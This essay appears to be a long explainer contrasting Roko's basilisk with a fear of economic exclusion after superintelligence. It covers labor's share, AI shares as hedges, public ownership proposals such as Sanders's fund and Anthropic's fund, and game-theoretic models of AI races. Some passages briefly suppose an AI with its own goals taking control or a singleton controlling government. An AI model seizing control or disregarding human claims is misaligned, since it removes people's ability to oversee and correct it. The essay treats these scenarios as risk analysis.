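### Employees, investors, companies and states

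The exclusion version applies best to people who have little influence over AI. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company barely changes when superintelligence arrives, so she is nearly right to think it will come whatever she does. Most employees also have only their work to sell, so if it stops earning much, they can't wait for better times as owners of land or shares can.

An investor already has capital and is more likely to fear falling behind. Suppose all capital grows a thousandfold after superintelligence. Someone with $10,000 in savings would then have $10 million, but someone with $10 million in AI shares would have $10 billion. Alexander's essay adds that AI shares might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else just before superintelligence, so the gap could widen before it became fixed. Investors can spread their money over several rival companies, which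 an engineer with one job can't do. They can also get a stake without doing much to speed AI up by buying existing shares, because the money goes to the previous owner. Buying new shares pays for chips and researchers.

NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* says AI companies expect the winner to take everything and doubt that their rivals would use the technology wisely. A company may therefore race because it thinks it would be more responsible than its rivals, a motive that a frightened job applicant doesn't need. Premise 1 is also less secure for a leading company, because its rivals may be hurrying partly in response to it.

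States fear losing military and economic power to each other, and a state that is falling behind, unlike an employee, can go to war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the beliefs that would make the United States race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence is decisive enough to justify racing, a rival such as China that understood this might go to war to avoid losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. So a state might accept that premises 1 to 4 describe what happens if nobody agrees to stop, and still reject the advice.

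### Who has compared it with the basilisk

Explicit comparisons are rare and loose. The closest is *The Basilisk Is the Race, Not the Model*, an undated post on a personal blog, written after attacks on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It says the basilisk appears to AI labs as other AI labs, which will inflict "irrelevance" on those who chose not to contribute. On this view, companies, states, workers and users all feel they have to accelerate, and nobody in particular is to blame.

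The post is right that the pressure can exist without a villain, but it treats irrelevance as a kind of revenge. A lab that wins the race makes its rivals irrelevant by having the better product. This would happen even if they had never considered holding back, so it isn't a punishment for restraint. The post also treats the four groups alike, although a lab can change the pace of the race in a way that a user can't.

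The Defector column, with its complaint about inevitability, bears only on premise 1 and does not discuss who will own the results.

### The two versions side by side

| | Punishment version | Exclusion version |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a threatener? | Yes, the future AI. | Usually not. Employers and owners follow their ordinary interests. |
| Must anyone predict anyone? | Yes. People must predict how the AI will treat them, and the AI must reason about their predictions. | No. People need only a forecast of wages and wealth. |
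| Does the harm cost the AI anything? | Yes. Punishing uses resources and comes too late to change anything. | No. Sharing the gains has a cost, and keeping them does not. |
| Does causal decision theory give you a reason to help? | Only if the AI would really punish you, and an AI that followed the same theory would not. | Yes, if premises 1 to 4 are true and a stake is cheap enough. |
| What does refusal achieve? | If the AI can foresee it, the threat is not worth making. | One person's refusal leaves that person without a stake. |
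| Are you safer if you have never heard the argument? | Yes. | No. |
| What saves you? | Having given enough. | Owning a stake, however you came by it. |

The exclusion version avoids the hardest questions about Roko's version. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* reports an apparent consensus on LessWrong that acausal extortion does not work on people, but finds the usual reasons for this inconclusive. A worker who fears having nothing to sell does not need to settle that dispute. Her forecast may be badly wrong, but it is about an economy, and she can look at wages, share prices and what AI can do.

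This version of the fear also avoids the problems of Pascal's mugging, because it involves ordinary probabilities and an ordinary loss. Suppose that a stake costs Alice 20 and that she will lose 50 without one if premises 1 to 4 are all true. A stake is then worthwhile if the chance that they are all true is above 40%. If she gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, the combined chance is about 41%, and a stake is barely worthwhile. If she gives each a 70% chance, the combined chance is about 24%, and it isn't.

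If Alice buys shares in the wrong company, she loses her money, but the company that wins has no particular reason to hurt her for it. Rival possibilities therefore don't cancel out as they do in Roko's argument, where the winning AI might punish donors to the wrong project.

The two arguments also threaten different people. Roko's AI spares anyone who never knew about existential risk. Not knowing about superintelligence would not protect a truck driver from a changed economy, so explaining the exclusion version to him does not make him a target and might help him prepare. Working on AI would not guarantee a stake either. An engineer who spent ten years building AI may have no stake if she sold her shares early, while someone who inherits AI shares has one without having done any of the work.

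Roko's AI has a reason to punish only if it reasons roughly as logical decision theories prescribe. In the exclusion version, the same reasoning may instead persuade an engineer to stay out of work on superintelligence. If thousands of other engineers think exactly as she does, her choice in effect settles theirs, as it would for a player facing her own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. If they all stay out, superintelligence might come later, and governments would have more time to decide who gets the proceeds. But engineers don't all think alike. Those who join for the salary will join whatever she decides, so their choices give her no reason to stay out.

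### What one person's refusal can do

The most important difference concerns refusal. In the blackmail game, Alice lost nothing if she was known to refuse all threats, because Bob then had no reason to threaten her.

In the exclusion version, she can face the same two losses as under a real threat, 20 for getting a stake and 50 for going without, but she no longer has a way to lose nothing. The employer who replaces her with a cheaper machine does so to save money, not to make her join an AI company, so he has no reason to stop when he learns that she never will. A reputation for stubbornness, which helps against a blackmailer, therefore doesn't protect her from a fall in the price of labor.

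If enough people refused, they might still change the outcome. Engineers could delay the technology by staying away, and voters could change who benefits from it. The Argument makes this reply to the "Normie Handbook." It says that whether someone began tinkering with Claude in 2025 or 2026 will have little to do with whether a permanent underclass emerges or who ends up in it, so worried people should go into politics. Politics can also help after superintelligence arrives, because a government can tax the winners and pay everyone else. Victims of Roko's AI would have no such remedy, since a singleton would control the government too.

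### When exclusion becomes a threat again

All this assumes that nobody leaves people out to influence them. Suppose instead that an AI company wants to support everyone on Earth and expects to be able to do so at trivial cost, but announces that only people who backed it before superintelligence arrived will receive anything. If the company had no hope of influencing anyone, it would pay everyone. It would therefore rather not withhold the money, which makes the announcement a threat in Schelling's sense.

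If the company loses 10 in goals it cares about by leaving out one person, gains 100 from one person's backing, and Alice's losses are the same as before, this is the blackmail game again, with the same threshold of 1 person in 11. If the company knows that everyone will refuse, it does better to drop the policy and give them all a share, so refusal works here, though it doesn't against a market.

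Such a company would be more convincing than Roko's AI because it already exists. It can publish its terms and sign contracts, so nobody has to guess how an unbuilt machine will reason. It would have trouble carrying out its threat after superintelligence arrives, because it will need no more backers and will want to share. But its early backers may hold it to the original terms, because every latecomer reduces what they get. They would be like the third party in Schelling's house sale, who collects if the buyer breaks his commitment.

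Ordinary employee shares are not a threat of this kind. A company gives shares to its engineers because it wants their work, and leaves strangers out because including them would dilute everyone else's shares. It would do so even if it didn't care how the strangers behaved. Similarly, a government that pays an AI dividend only to its own citizens is probably just saving money. But if it pays all its citizens except those who campaigned against the AI project, it is punishing them, and the prospect of losing the dividend is a threat to anyone thinking of joining the campaign.

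Something like this has happened on a small scale. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on commitment races, left OpenAI in 2024, the company initially made his equity conditional on a promise not to criticize it. OpenAI could put this pressure on him only because he had a stake to lose. As OnLabor reports, he spoke out anyway, and in June he and eight other current and former employees published an open letter accusing OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI. His baseline is easy to identify because he had already earned the equity and would have kept it if the company had not cared what he said.

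## Whether a share held now would matter after superintelligence

A stake in AI is worth a sacrifice only if human work comes to earn little, the gains go to people who already hold a stake, and people without one can't easily get one later. These are the second, third and fourth premises of the exclusion version. The case for all three depends on how AI affects capital, which is economists' term for everything productive apart from labor, such as machines, buildings, software and data centers.

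### Labor's share and capital's share

Workers receive part of a country's income as wages, and the owners of capital receive most of the rest as profits, interest and rent. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) write that capital's share in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%. They argue that the share has been stable because machines need workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more.

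Machines that needed no workers would remove this brake. The table shows an invented economy with 100 workers.

| | Today | More machines, workers still needed | Machines can do all the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 65 | 84 | 10 |
| Income from capital | 35 | 36 | 990 |
| Labor's share | 65% | 70% | 1% |

In the middle column, owners have many more machines but earn hardly anything extra from them. In the last column, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and no employer will pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job. The income of a worker who owns nothing falls from 0.65 to 0.10 while the economy grows tenfold. A worker who owns a thousandth of the capital, which is a tenth of an equal share among the 100 workers, gets 0.99 from it. This more than replaces her lost wages, so even a small stake can matter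 a great deal.

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) finds that existing automation increases inequality, partly by raising the incomes of people who own capital. The more extreme version of this may never happen. If AI leaves even a few important jobs that only people can do, demand for those workers could soar. Trammell and Patel accept that labor's share of income might then rise, but they expect AI to take over those jobs too. *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (Bond and Kremens, 2023) derives a condition that determines whether the owners of capital end up with all of a country's income, so even near-total automation doesn't guarantee that they will.

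### Why starting wealth might last

People who start with nothing usually get ahead by working, and occasionally by founding a company. Investors today have to find talented founders and let them keep part of what they create. If an AI can run a start-up and anyone with enough computing capacity can copy that AI, investors no longer need the founder. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the society that might follow, a richer and more unequal Norway where people owe their standing to what a relative did before AGI ("oh, my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI").

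Wealth is already distributed much less evenly than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if all income came from capital. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in their homes, which are of no use in automated production.

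The gap could also keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and get better returns. If two families start with equal capital that earns 20% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half its returns and reinvests the rest, the first will be about 78 times as rich as the second after 50 years. According to Trammell and Patel, accumulating capital pushed returns down and wages up in the past, which limited this divergence. They think the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, was wrong about the past for this reason but is probably right about the future.

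Their advice to readers who want to keep up is to start accumulating early, get into private AI companies and take unusual risks: "you will probably go bust, but it is your only hope of catching up." This is much less comforting than the usual advice to buy a few shares. A small stake might keep someone out of poverty, but it would not preserve their place in the wealth ranking, because they would have to spend their returns while richer people reinvested theirs.

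### What could make a stake worthless

Alexander's essay lists eight reasons to doubt that the distribution of wealth will become permanent. The first is that AI might kill everyone. Shares would also be useless if an AI with its own goals took control and ignored human claims. People who want a stake can reply that it insures them against the other futures, just as fire insurance is worth buying even though it pays nothing after a flood. But the more likely disaster is, the less a stake is worth. In the earlier example, a stake was worth its cost to Alice only if the premises were more than 40% likely to be true. If she thinks disaster is 30% likely, the premises must hold in more than 57% of the remaining futures.

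Property rights might not survive superintelligence, even if people do. A share is an entry in a register, and its owner relies on courts and police to make the company honor it. A small group with sole control of a superintelligence might have no reason to fear courts or police. Critics of the "grab the bag" advice point to the Roman senators, who amassed huge estates while many small farmers became dependent on them. The senators still lost power when the western empire collapsed, and new military elites replaced them.

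A benevolent superintelligence might also abolish differences in wealth. Alexander is not optimistic about this, because it would require companies to tell each AI to follow its own moral judgment. Companies and governments would each rather have AI obey them.

Alexander's reasoning implies that property has a fair chance of surviving. An AI that does what its developers intend will respect ownership if they tell it to obey the law, and most of the people who could write its instructions have a reason to include this one, because they own a great deal. Small investors are still in a weak position, because if the company decided to ignore the law, their shares could depend on whether the AI obeyed the company or the government. He suggests that the White House could ask companies now to make their models side with the government in such a conflict.

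Shareholders can also lose out legally. If a company doubles its number of shares, a 1% stake becomes 0.5%. This does no harm if the buyers paid a fair price, but insiders who issued themselves cheap shares would take value from the other shareholders. Governments can also tax or take shares. A bill before the US Senate would take half of every shareholder's stake in the largest AI companies.

An investor can also pick the wrong asset. Alexander points out that the computing revolution did not enrich IBM and the internet did not enrich Yahoo. He thinks Nvidia, which designs AI chips, is a good bet for the early stages, but its work is intellectual, so a superintelligence could do it. He recommends index funds, which hold shares in many companies, because he thinks the possible gains are too large to risk missing by trying to pick the winners.

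### Whether people without a stake would be poor

An economy run by superintelligence might produce so much that nobody needs a stake to live well, contrary to what the exclusion version assumes. Alexander imagines a world in which money buys little except prestige goods, such as antiques from before superintelligence. He also imagines people living in virtual worlds where anyone can be the richest person around. Some real things would remain scarce, though. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. More importantly, abundance does not give anybody a say in how the AI is used, so someone could live better than a millionaire does today and still be powerless.

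In the invented economy, a 10% tax on income from capital, divided equally among the 100 workers, would give each of them 0.99, as much as the worker with the small stake received after having to buy it. Premise 3 can therefore be true of how markets distribute income without anyone ending up poor.

Alexander considers government intervention "pretty likely," since voters who reject a wealth tax today might change their minds when faced with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make redistribution easier, because governments would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work, and because voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

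Moving capital to avoid taxes would also be easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If capital earns 5% a year and she sends all new investment to the other country, she needs around a decade to have twice as much there as in the first. If it earns 100%, she needs at most a year. Robot factories could go almost anywhere because they don't need a local workforce. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global tax on capital would reliably limit inequality, and they describe the prospect of agreeing on one as "perhaps not entirely hopeless." Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) treats the need for such a tax as a separate claim from the collapse of labor's share. Even if labor's share collapsed, a country could keep everyone out of poverty without a global tax, because this takes far less money than stopping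 the richest from getting further ahead, and the country could raise it even if some of its capital left.

Political will may be a bigger obstacle than capital flight, because governments will have less reason to look after people whose work they don't need. Some economists have argued that democracy spread because industrial workers had economic power. Trammell and Patel reply that people could keep power by other means, including the ability to cause destruction, which AI may make more common. They compare this to how people could go to the gym when physical work no longer kept them fit. The comparison is not very reassuring, since they acknowledge that obesity rose as physical work declined.

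Ordinary people will have AI too, and may be able to use it to get ahead while it still needs someone to direct it, because a small team with good tools can do what once took a large company. This becomes less plausible once AI can do the directing, since equally good AI advisers would leave everyone's share of the total unchanged.

People who own no AI shares before superintelligence might still be able to gain a share of the wealth afterwards. Alexander imagines that capital grows a thousandfold in a year and that everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Anyone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later. With growth that fast, premise 4 fails as long as governments pay people something and let them invest it. These latecomers would escape poverty but remain far poorer than someone who started with $1 billion, who would have $1 trillion by then.

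The fear of poverty is therefore mostly a fear about what governments will do. Falling permanently behind is a harder fear to answer, but a typical employee or small investor would fall behind even with a share.

### AI shares as insurance

Someone who doubts that governments will help may want a hedge, which is an investment that pays off when something else goes wrong. If AI destroys your job and makes AI companies enormously valuable, shares in those companies will rise just when you need the money.

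*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) calculates what such insurance should cost. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and the preface, and AI agents produced most of the rest. In the model, a typical household faces a small chance each year of a "singularity," a sudden leap in AI productivity. In the main example, total consumption rises by half but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Dividends from AI stocks rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while dividends from other stocks rise by 20%.

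Households therefore bid up the price of AI shares. If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. A dollar in AI shares pays 3.8 cents a year before the singularity, compared with 7.5 cents from other shares. Afterwards it pays 12 cents, compared with 9. The buyer gives up about half of her dividends every year until the singularity, which may never come, to get about a third more afterwards.

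She also needs a lot of savings. At these prices, a family that wanted $50,000 a year from AI shares after the singularity would have to buy about $414,000 worth beforehand. The people with the most to fear from losing their wages don't have that much money, and 42% of Americans own no shares.

The hedge fails if AI causes human extinction. In Chen's model, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares, relative to dividends, if there is no such risk, but only 1.7 times as much if one singularity in five is fatal, because the hedge pays out less often. The hedge also fails if the gains go to companies whose shares the public can't buy. Trammell and Patel report that the portion of US corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The company that matters most may not exist yet, and by the time a company sells shares to the public, its founders and early backers have usually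 made much of the gain.

Being unable to insure yourself might also be a reason to oppose AI. In another of the model's examples, the household gains from seven singularities out of ten and loses from the other three. If it is cautious enough, it will give up 1% of its consumption forever to stop AI development, even though society as a whole would gain from it. As Chen points out in the preface, the paper's general proposition is wrong as stated but holds if there is no risk of extinction. Under the exclusion version, people who fear being left out should join the builders, but those who can't get a stake may do better to vote for a ban.

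The model also supports redistribution. Suppose a larger singularity multiplies total consumption by ten but halves the household's. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, with 27% of the proceeds wasted, would leave the household consuming three and a half times as much as before. When the economy has grown that much, even a very inefficient government can make everyone better off. Bond and Kremens also favor a basic income funded by taxes.

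### Proposals to spread ownership

Several people and companies have proposed giving the public a stake before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom's 2025 open global investment model is the closest to existing markets. Private companies would build AGI under government supervision, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Chen's household could then invest in private companies that are now closed to it, but the model would do little for people with no savings unless their governments bought shares for them. Some critics also object to making founders and early investors vastly rich for work that the critics believe put everyone in danger, although governments could still tax very large gains.

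The windfall clause requires less of the public. Researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020 that AI companies should promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous, for instance more than 1% of the world's output. The promise costs a company little to make because it will probably never have to pay. But if payment did come due, the company would by then be one of the most powerful organizations on Earth, and the promise might be difficult to enforce. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. Investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to a nonprofit. Alexander thought this was about as responsible as an AI company could be. OpenAI announced plans to change the structure in December 2024 and has since dropped the cap, before there was any windfall to share.

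In an April 2026 policy document, OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy. OpenAI also warned in the document that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI," as The Decoder reported. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes its policy ideas as "early and exploratory," so the proposal is not a commitment.

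In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* summarizes the report, which relied on two people familiar with early conversations. Under the proposal, other leading AI companies would give up similar stakes, and the deal would probably need an act of Congress. OpenAI declined to comment. The government would own part of a company it is supposed to regulate, a drawback that Abdullahi (2026) also raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

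Sanders's bill goes much further. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, at first more than $1,000 a person. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts, including those that reach that size later. The public would therefore get a stake in companies that don't exist yet, which no private investor can buy today. The bill's main weakness is political. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled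 by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to become law under the Republicans.

On October 18, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* reports that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above an undisclosed baseline. If each rise is measured from the last and the board approves every addition, a hundredfold rise in the company's value would bring the fund's stake to 27%. The fund might give money to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations," according to an Anthropic blog post quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic will own the fund, and nobody outside the company has a right to a payment.

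Musk responded that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. The next day he promised every child in America one share in SpaceX, which had absorbed his AI company xAI in February. A week later, he had not said which children would qualify, when in 2027 they would get the shares, or how (Cellini, 2026, *A Share of the Rent*). President Trump said the shares would go into "Trump Accounts," government-backed savings accounts for children. Families generally can't sell shares in these accounts for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first.

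| Proposal | Value when announced | Value per recipient | Would the public have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI for the US government | $42.6 billion | About $125 per American | Unclear |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | About $20,600 per American | Yes, through the commission |
| Anthropic's fund | About $100 billion | No fixed recipients | No, Anthropic owns the fund |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | $10.5 billion | $146 per child | Hardly any |

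Most of these sums are too small to reassure anyone today, but they would grow with the value of the companies. If SpaceX shares rose a thousandfold, each child's gift would be worth $146,000. People don't have to buy a public stake, and it works as a hedge because it pays most in the futures they fear.

Smaller stakes would not replace wages if growth were less dramatic. If AI took most jobs but AI companies became only ten times as valuable, Sanders's fund would pay each person about $10,000 a year. The OpenAI stake would pay each person about $60 a year if the government paid out 5% of it annually. A 5% stake can replace wages only if the economy grows enormously, and in that case a modest tax could replace them too.

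None of the companies' offers would do much about powerlessness. Cellini cites a calculation that giving a share to every American child would cut Musk's control of SpaceX's votes, now more than 82%, by about a tenth of a percentage point. Of the four proposals in the table, only Sanders's bill clearly lets the public's representatives overrule a company. But it would give seven people chosen by politicians half of the votes, so it would reassure only those who trust politicians more than they trust Musk.

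People who are given shares may not keep them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the economy. The rules on Trump Accounts would delay such sales but not prevent them. A fund that pays dividends and never distributes its shares avoids this problem. Alaska has run such a fund on its oil money for decades, and it paid every resident $1,000 in 2025.

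Sanders's fund, Musk's shares and the OpenAI stake would all go to Americans. People elsewhere may need help more. Poor countries have grown mainly by putting cheap labor to better use, and Trammell and Patel expect this kind of growth to end once machines can replace the workers. Natural resources would not make up for the loss, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income. A factory worker in Bangladesh has about as much to fear from automation as one in Ohio, but she can't vote for the politicians who would tax the AI companies.

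## How fear of being left out could produce a race

If enough people join the builders because they fear being left without a stake, superintelligence may arrive sooner than many of them want. It may also be more dangerous, because developers who are afraid of being overtaken spend less time on testing. This can happen even if everyone understands the danger, as a simple model from game theory shows.

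### Two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or hold back. If there is no catastrophe and both made the same choice, they get equal shares worth 80 each. If only one raced, it becomes the sole stakeholder and gets 100, while the excluded company gets 60. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. Its probability is 1% if neither races, r if both race, and half of r if only one does. The numbers are invented. With r at 10%, the average payoffs are:

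| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 79.2, B 79.2 | A 57, B 95 |
| A races | A 95, B 57 | A 72, B 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (95 instead of 79.2) or races (72 instead of 57). B is in the same position, so both race. They still end up with equal shares, but the risk of catastrophe rises from 1% to 10%, and each gets 72 instead of 79.2.

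Whether a company should race depends on the risk, r. If its rival races, racing is worth 80(1 − r) and holding back is worth 60(1 − r/2), so racing is better only when r is below 40%. If its rival holds back, racing is worth 100(1 − r/2) and holding back is worth 79.2, so racing is better until r reaches 41.6%. Above 41.6%, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Between 40% and 41.6%, each company does better by doing the opposite of the other, as in the game of Chicken.

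So two selfish companies that know the odds could accept a risk of nearly 40%. At that risk, each gets about 48 from the race, instead of the 79.2 each could have had.

### What the loser gets

A company races to avoid exclusion if its rival is racing, and to get ahead if its rival is holding back. Raising the excluded company's payoff above 60 reduces the fear of exclusion, but it doesn't reduce the hope of winning unless the increase comes out of the winner's payoff.

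If the excluded company gets x, racing against a company that also races is worthwhile only when r is below (80 − x)/(80 − x/2). The table compares this limit with the limits for racing against a company that holds back.

| Excluded company gets | Limit on r against a racer | Limit against a company that holds back, if the winner keeps 100 | Same, if the winner pays for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
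| 60 | 40% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| 70 | 22.2% | 41.6% | 24% |
| 75 | 11.8% | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| 80 | 0% | 41.6% | 2% |

Suppose the risk, r, is 30% and a government uses money from elsewhere to raise the loser's payoff to 70. Neither company would race out of fear, but each would still race if it expected the other to hold back, so one of them probably will. If the winner has to pay for the increase instead, both hold back. Small transfers do little, since preventing a race at a risk of 10% would require the winner to leave the loser with about 77, nearly an equal share.

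Harsher exclusion changes the kind of game. If the excluded company gets only 40 and the winner still gets 100, racing against a racer is the better choice until r reaches 66.7%, but racing against a company that holds back is still better only until r reaches 41.6%. Between those figures, neither company wants to beat the other. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would, and would race only if it feared the other would race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a rabbit alone.

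### Why one employee may join at almost any risk

An engineer deciding whether to join one of the companies faces a different choice, because she has very little effect on r. Suppose the race has already begun and r is 50%, high enough that both companies would be better off holding back. If there is no catastrophe, she will get 80 with a stake and 60 without one. Joining raises the risk by 0.002 percentage points. She can expect 30 if she stays out and just under 40 if she joins.

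At a risk of 90%, the figures are 6 and just under 8, so she still joins. A catastrophe would make her stake worthless, but it would also take away everything she would have had without a stake. With r at 50%, even a star researcher who raised the risk by one percentage point would gain by joining. Only someone who raised it by more than 12.5 points would do better by staying away.

If 10,000 engineers reason like this, together they raise the risk from 50% to 70%. Each can then expect 24, less than the 30 they could have expected if they had all stayed out.

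*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an OpenAI researcher who reasons the same way. The researcher thinks OpenAI will probably destroy the world with or without them, and that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down. The job also pays very well. The supplement presents this reasoning as part of the explanation for the race, but probably not the main part.

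### How much care to take

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

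A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The paper calls e "enmity," but fear of exclusion is enough to produce it, even if the teams don't hate each other. For example, a team that would get 100 if it won and 60 if a rival won has an enmity of 0.4.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams and both e and μ at 1, the safety level is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. Halving the enmity makes both teams choose full safety.

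If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it took more care, the runner-up could gain by cutting its own precautions enough to overtake it.

The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All are public |
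|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous. More teams usually do too, but if each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Surprisingly, more information also usually makes the race more dangerous. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, the race is safer when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own.

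### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a pause is impossible often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that this is true only when the risk is low. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, and a side that builds alone either wins or causes "doom." If W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is, building alone is worse than not building once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), and the game becomes a stag hunt. That threshold is 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

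The post responds to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%." That would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good. A commenter points out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from aging and death could value winning a great deal, so it would take a higher chance of doom to deter him.

The same formula explains one of the limits in the two-company game. A company that races alone gains 20.8 if all goes well and loses 79.2 if it doesn't, so it should stop when its own chance of causing a catastrophe reaches 20.8%. This happens when r is 41.6%.

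Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race, which seems to contradict the post. Suppose deploying an AI costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000, and the loser gets nothing. The side that deploys first expects 0.8V − 200 − 10, where V is the value of a safe AI. The other side expects −200, because the catastrophe would hit it too. The 200 cancels out, so being first is better whenever V is above 12.5. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region." Doubling the cost of the catastrophe leaves the lower value at 12.5 and raises the upper one to 512.5.

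Tan compares deploying first with waiting while a rival deploys an equally dangerous AI. The post also considers what happens if nobody builds one. Both results appear in the two-company game if a single racer is as dangerous as two. If the rival races, racing is then the best reply at any risk below 100%, because the risk is the same either way. If the rival holds back, racing is the best reply only when r is below 20.8%. The size of the catastrophe can therefore deter someone who thinks the other side might stop, but not someone who is sure it will go ahead.

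One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49% of it for the sides to wait as long as a planner who cared about both would want. A modest windfall payment would be far too small.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also allows for differences between the players. Its formulas imply that, in a winner-take-all contest between two equally capable states with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, each will pause if the other does once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Once catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, each will pause even if the other races. Between those thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls the world of "Trust." If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

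One state's lead over the other can prevent a joint pause. Suppose the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The state that is behind races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

### Stopping together

In a stag hunt, each side needs to know that the other has stopped and will stay stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop developing but can't start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of risk. At that level, a firm left racing alone would want to stop too, so either firm can stop knowing that the other will follow. If the firms find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

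The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. Faster detection doesn't always help here, because it makes each firm more tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

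In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause while safety research catches up and then resume. The paper concentrates on equilibria in which firms respond to the current situation and not to past behavior. When the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. When the risk is high, firms can keep to the pace of safety research, and unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both are possible, and a firm can't get the better outcome just by slowing down. In one example, a firm whose rival is determined to race gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races immediately.

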